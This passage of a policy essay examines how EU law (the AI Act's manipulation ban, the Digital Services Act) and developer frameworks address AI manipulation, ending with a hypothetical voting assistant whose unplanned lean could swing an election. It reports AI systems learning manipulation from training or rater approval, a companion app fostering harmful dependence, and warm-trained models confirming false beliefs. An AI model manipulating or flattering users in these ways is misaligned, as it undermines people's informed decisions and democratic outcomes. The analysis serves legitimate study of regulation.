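3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
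4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but most of the Act's other rules took effect in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices, with manipulation and deception first.

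The first condition applies to both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. If a bank's chatbot manipulated customers, the developer and the bank might both be held responsible.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the second condition covered only subliminal techniques in the Commission's original proposal, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. The condition is now broader than Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, because it includes influence that people notice but cannot resist. Zaire recognised the baby advertisements as targeted and doubted her decision anyway, so her awareness alone would not exempt them from the ban. The European Commission says the ban is meant to prevent AI systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is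 close to Renzo's view.

In the Commission's view, the ban's phrase "purposefully manipulative" also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system might learn to do so because its training data contained many examples of manipulation, or because raters scored manipulative answers higher. The second route resembles Pepp and colleagues' condition that an influence is manipulative only if it occurs partly because it works. For the first route, the Commission cites a 2023 taxonomy by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which separates a system's incentives, its intent, the harm it does and how covert its influence is. In 2024, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues distinguished the harm in a manipulative process from the harm in its outcome, a distinction that Google DeepMind's experiment on manipulative tactics also uses.

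One of the European Commission's examples is a chatbot that its provider designed to encourage healthy living. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise without rest or water, and one of them could foreseeably have a heart attack, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend this. The provider is held responsible because it could have foreseen the danger and took no suitable steps to prevent it, a test close to Graff's standard of negligence.

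The Commission would not apply the ban if manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions. It takes a similar view of chatbots that generate false information, provided that the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive settings, such as elections. A campaign whose chatbot produced false claims as a by-product of trying to persuade voters would therefore struggle to rely on this exception.

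The third condition, a substantial impact on behaviour, excludes much of the influence that Benn and Lazar worry about. Regulators normally judge impact by the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, and an advertisement with a 0.5% chance of changing someone's vote hardly impairs the average viewer's ability to decide. The Commission allows regulators to look at particular individuals instead when the average is a poor guide, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. For this to help the 10,000 voters who switched, someone would have to identify them.

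### Harm that builds up in one person or across many

The fourth condition makes the ban narrower than the philosophical case for it. Raz and Garnett think someone can lose autonomy through manipulation without being harmed in any other way. The European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It says the ban does not cover this chatbot because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is lasting. A smoker who had never agreed to the techniques could still say that the chatbot had bypassed her judgement. The Commission treats consent separately, and says that a language course that uses subliminal techniques does not manipulate learners who knowingly choose it. Garnett says much the same about a smoker who hires a hypnotist.

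The Commission classes as manipulation a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Sharely could exploit Alice's mood in the same way without breaking this part of the AI Act, because the ban requires significant harm and buying two concert tickets does not meet that threshold. Consumer law might protect her better, since it covers misleading and aggressive practices and has no such threshold. Article 5 also bans AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says that loneliness does not count, because anyone may feel it.

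The ban covers harm that builds up over time if it builds up in one person. The Commission notes that psychological harm in particular may accumulate this way and be hard to see at first. Its example is a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, until some are at risk of suicide. This harm can occur even if no single message is dangerous. In deciding whether harm is significant, regulators may also consider how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how many people it affects.

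However, the Commission adds that the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case", so a large number of trivial effects would apparently not be enough. The guidelines are not entirely consistent, since they also ask regulators to consider indirect and systemic effects, and a court might give those more weight. But the Commission wants regulators to read all the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. This is a fair reason for caution, since a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover should be able to tell beforehand what the law forbids. Read narrowly, the ban is well suited to Irving's nagging, if an AI system did it, but not to a slight influence on two million voters.

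### The duty to look for systemic risks

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) focuses on the service rather than on a technique or a victim. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to identify and assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include damage to fundamental rights, such as human dignity and freedom of information, and damage to elections, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) address. Prighter's *Article 34*, which reproduces the provision, also lists serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

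A newsfeed that leaves a population slightly more frightened could fall under this duty even if no user could show that it had changed her behaviour. The company has to assess what its ranking system does and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, whether or not anyone has identified a manipulator.

The weakness of this approach is that companies assess themselves, although independent auditors check their annual reports. According to the DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*, the Act lists categories of systemic risk but contains no general definition of it. When the campaign groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the second round of reports, one of their benchmarks was whether companies described systemic risk as structural or as misuse. Misuse belongs in the reports because the Act covers it too, but it is easier for companies to write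 about than the risks of their own design. A company that writes only about foreign governments with fake accounts has not addressed those design risks.

The duty recently reached AI chatbots when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that services qualify at 45 million average monthly users in the EU, that 28 have now qualified, and that the latest three have until January 2027 to comply. The designation concerns search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function will be subject to risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. They expect the Commission to answer many of the open questions as it supervises ChatGPT over the coming months.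 One is how far the duty extends to conversations in which ChatGPT runs no search, such as one where a user asks whether to leave her husband.

### What developers test for

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. They place manipulation under malicious use, with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and human autonomy under systemic risks, with job losses. Systemic risks are those that come from the widespread use of AI across society. The section on autonomy includes losses that can occur without manipulation. In one study it cites, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI.

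The division fits the evidence fairly well. Researchers can test whether a model persuades someone in ten minutes, but Bengio and colleagues say there are no methods yet for detecting how small losses of autonomy might add up across a society. However, emotional dependence on AI companions appears on both sides of the division. The division also separates manipulation from loss of autonomy, although Bengio and colleagues note that many ethicists object to manipulation because it takes away people's control over their own behaviour.

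Developers mostly test for malicious use. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and they have treated persuasion in different ways. In its first framework, from 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. It removed persuasion in April 2025, saying it would deal with it through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Its threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which both companies signed,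 also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

These policies mainly address what a model could do for someone who wanted to manipulate people. That capability is dangerous and worth assessing, and a threshold helps a developer decide when to add safeguards. But a model that very slightly favored one side in every political conversation would probably stay below any threshold. Standard tests can also miss faults that matter over many conversations. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs, yet scored about as well as other models on benchmarks.

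Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, covers both kinds of influence. On manipulation, Anthropic asks Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass anyone's rational agency, and to appeal to emotions or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

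Anthropic also gives reasons based on scale. Because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Copies of a given model are identical, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and these can compound. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own opinions and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

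This is a structural reason for a rule about individual conversations, but such a rule has limits. A model could follow it faithfully and still lean toward one side, because a single conversation doesn't reveal what happened in a million others. Reluctance to disclose the lean wouldn't serve as a warning sign if nobody had noticed it. Finding the lean would require comparing many conversations, and the company that runs the model is by far the best placed to do that.

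### A voting assistant that leans

Suppose a country has nine million voters, and three million of them ask the same AI assistant for advice before an election. A user tells it what she cares about, and it compares the parties' programmes and answers her questions. Everything it says is true. It offers arguments for every party and never urges anyone to choose. But when the Centre Party and another party suit a user about equally well, it tends to give slightly better arguments for the Centre Party. Nobody planned this, and the developer doesn't know which part of the training caused it. A notice at the start of every conversation mentions this tendency and links to the developer's tests.

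Ines, a nurse, can't decide between the Centre Party and its main rival. She reads the notice, talks to the assistant for 15 minutes, checks two of its claims and votes for the Centre Party.

Under the manipulation model, Ines has very little to complain about. The assistant did not deceive or pressure her, and she knew about the influence before it began. On Klenk's definition, a manipulator disregards whether his method reveals reasons to the other person, but this assistant routinely reveals reasons. Breakey's Anna suppressed evidence against her own position, whereas the assistant would have given Ines the best case against the Centre Party if she had asked. Garnett would look for someone whose will Ines is subject to, but nobody wanted her vote. She also asked for the advice, unlike the woman whose son sent her a medical study every morning.

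Strictly speaking, nobody even persuaded her. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna defines persuasion as intentional. Since many people think AI systems have no intentions, he prefers to call AI a "persuasive technology" and says that whoever uses it to change minds does the persuading. The developer of the voting assistant did not intend to win votes for anyone.

A critic could look for manipulation in how the lean arose. Perhaps the people who rated the assistant's answers during training preferred arguments that sounded moderate, as the Centre Party's usually do. The lean would then exist partly because it pleased people, which meets part of Pepp and colleagues' condition. But the condition also requires the influence to be bad in some way, for instance by exploiting a weakness, and a mild preference for moderate-sounding arguments is hardly one. The critic would have a better case if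 the lean worked only because users give too much weight to whichever argument comes first.

The ban in the AI Act would almost certainly not apply, since the assistant uses none of the forbidden techniques and Ines's ability to make an informed decision may well have improved. The Digital Services Act looks more promising, but its strictest duties begin at 45 million users in the EU. An assistant could advise a third of the voters in a small member state and still have far fewer users than that. The AI Act also classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence how people vote, but those rules don't apply until December 2027, and the developer could say it intended only to inform people.

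Yet the assistant might decide the election. If the lean leads 0.5% of its users to vote for the Centre Party instead of its rival, 15,000 people change their vote and the margin between the two parties moves by 30,000 votes. Nobody could judge this effect from Ines's conversation alone, without considering the assistant's position in the country.

The first difference is how many people the adviser reaches. Suppose Ines had an aunt who followed politics closely, was as honest as the assistant and had an equally slight lean. If the aunt advised twelve relatives, her lean would change 0.06 votes on average. Nobody would want a regulator to inspect her, even though each relative's conversation might have been exactly like the one Ines had with the assistant.

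Uniformity matters as much as reach. Suppose there were instead 100 assistants with 30,000 users each, all leaning as strongly as the first one but in independent directions, with half on average favouring the rival. Each would change 150 votes, so together they would still change 15,000. But most of these changes would cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about 150 times the square root of 100, or 1,500 votes. The margin would then typically move by about 3,000 votes instead of 30,000, so the leans would be much less likely to change the result of the election.

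A hundred brands of assistant would not provide this protection if they all ran on one underlying model. Their leans would then probably point the same way, and the margin would again move by close to 30,000 votes. The same caution applies to whether users have alternatives. Ines can consult a rival assistant, but if it runs on the same model, she may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Even an independent alternative protects only the people who use it. Her vote is one of nine million, and her switching does almost nothing about the influence on the other 2,999,999 users.

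Outside inspection would show voters whether the notice is accurate. The assistant doesn't hide its lean, but users have only the developer's word for how large it is. The lean might be twice as strong for young people, or might have changed with an update the week before the election. An electoral commission or a university could check by giving the assistant profiles of several thousand imaginary voters, then swapping the parties' names while keeping their policies the same. If the advice changes with the names, the assistant favours a party itself, not just its policies. The test would be cheap to repeat after every update, if the developer allowed it.

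If the inspectors found that the assistant leaned toward one party, somebody would have to be able to correct it. At present only the developer can, not the voters or the rival party, which has the strongest reason to object. Republican philosophers would call this domination, however scrupulous the developer is. A newspaper with the same reach and no serious competitors would raise the same concern. Many newspapers lean far more than this assistant does, but they are usually tolerable because competing newspapers lean the other way.

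### Whether structural questions can be rules

Lawyers have good reason to be uneasy about this kind of assessment. The AI Act's ban describes something that a company can avoid doing. A rule against having too much reach would give developers no such guidance, and it seems perverse to treat a service as more suspect because more people find it useful. It is also unclear how much uniformity is too much. The Digital Services Act leaves "systemic risks" undefined, which suggests that legislators have not found precise words either.

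Rules about manipulation are vague too. The Commission leaves it to judgement in each case whether an AI system "appreciably" impairs a decision and whether harm is "significant". Structural rules can be more exact, since a legislator can pick a number of users, as the EU did with its threshold of 45 million. For the voting assistant, a better threshold would be the share of a country's voters who use it. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. It can mark the point at which a service must let outsiders examine it, and passing it need not mean that the service has done wrong.

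Numbers alone can't establish that the assistant leans, because inspectors also need an idea of how it would behave if it didn't. Swapping the parties' names reveals favouritism towards a name, but an assistant might treat the names alike and still ask twelve questions about taxes and only one about housing. A party that cares mostly about housing would call this a lean, while the other parties might call it a fair reflection of what governments do. Perhaps no choice of questions is neutral. Inspectors could still report which parties gain from the assistant's choice and by how much, and leave voters to argue about whether it is fair.

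Another objection is that structural tests may identify a problem when no one is to blame. The developer of the voting assistant didn't plan the lean and has openly admitted that it exists. Punishing the developer for the outcome of an election would be unfair, and if the law can't punish anyone, the objector may wonder what the test is for.

This objection applies only to rules that assign blame for past conduct. Inspectors who find rust in a bridge can ask the owner to repair it without knowing who is to blame. Similarly, the law can require the developer to look for leans and reduce them, and penalise it only if it fails to do so. The developer may also not remain innocent. Once it knows that its assistant moves the margin by 30,000 votes and could do something about it, leaving the assistant unchanged becomes a choice, just as Candace's silence does after she finds the photograph of Stalin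 on his skis.

The reply is weaker when the influence comes from many companies, as with the fifty platforms. Suppose fifty small firms have built voting assistants on the same free model, which its makers no longer maintain. A law could still require every firm to test for the lean and publish the result, but it might be better to have a public body measure the combined effect. That body would then be responsible for finding the problem, though still no one would be responsible for having caused it.

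The most troubling objection is that a government office set up to keep political advice balanced could itself be biased. If the governing party appoints its director, three million voters will depend on an official with an interest in the election result. A biased official could also do more damage than an accidental bias, because he could adjust the advice whenever the polls changed. Benn and Lazar's worry about giving governments power over digital life applies especially here.

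The difficulty remains if the developer makes the correction. Before the correction, nobody had decided how the assistant should divide its best arguments between the parties. To remove the lean, the developer's staff have to decide. Even if they do so very fairly, the division will now be a policy rather than an accident, and the company will have learned how to adjust political advice for a third of the electorate. Anthropic's instruction to offer balanced perspectives also relies on a developer's decision, since Anthropic judges what balance is.

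Defenders of structural tests can reply that the remedy should spread power out wherever possible. Inspectors could be allowed to question the assistant and publish their findings, but not to change its answers. Each party could nominate some of the test's imaginary voters, so that no single body would choose them all. A law could require the developer to announce updates in the weeks before an election, or let users put the same question to another developer's assistant that runs on a different model. None of these measures gives an official control over what voters read.

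These measures have drawbacks. A small company may not be able to afford frequent inspections, and if it closed, its users would probably move to the largest assistant, giving it even more reach. The Digital Services Act reduces this danger by reserving its heaviest duties for very large services. Publication may also fail to change anything. Ines read the notice and reasonably used the assistant anyway, because it was helpful and the lean was slight. If three million people do the same, the margin still moves by 30,000 votes, and the country must either accept that or give somebody the power to correct it.
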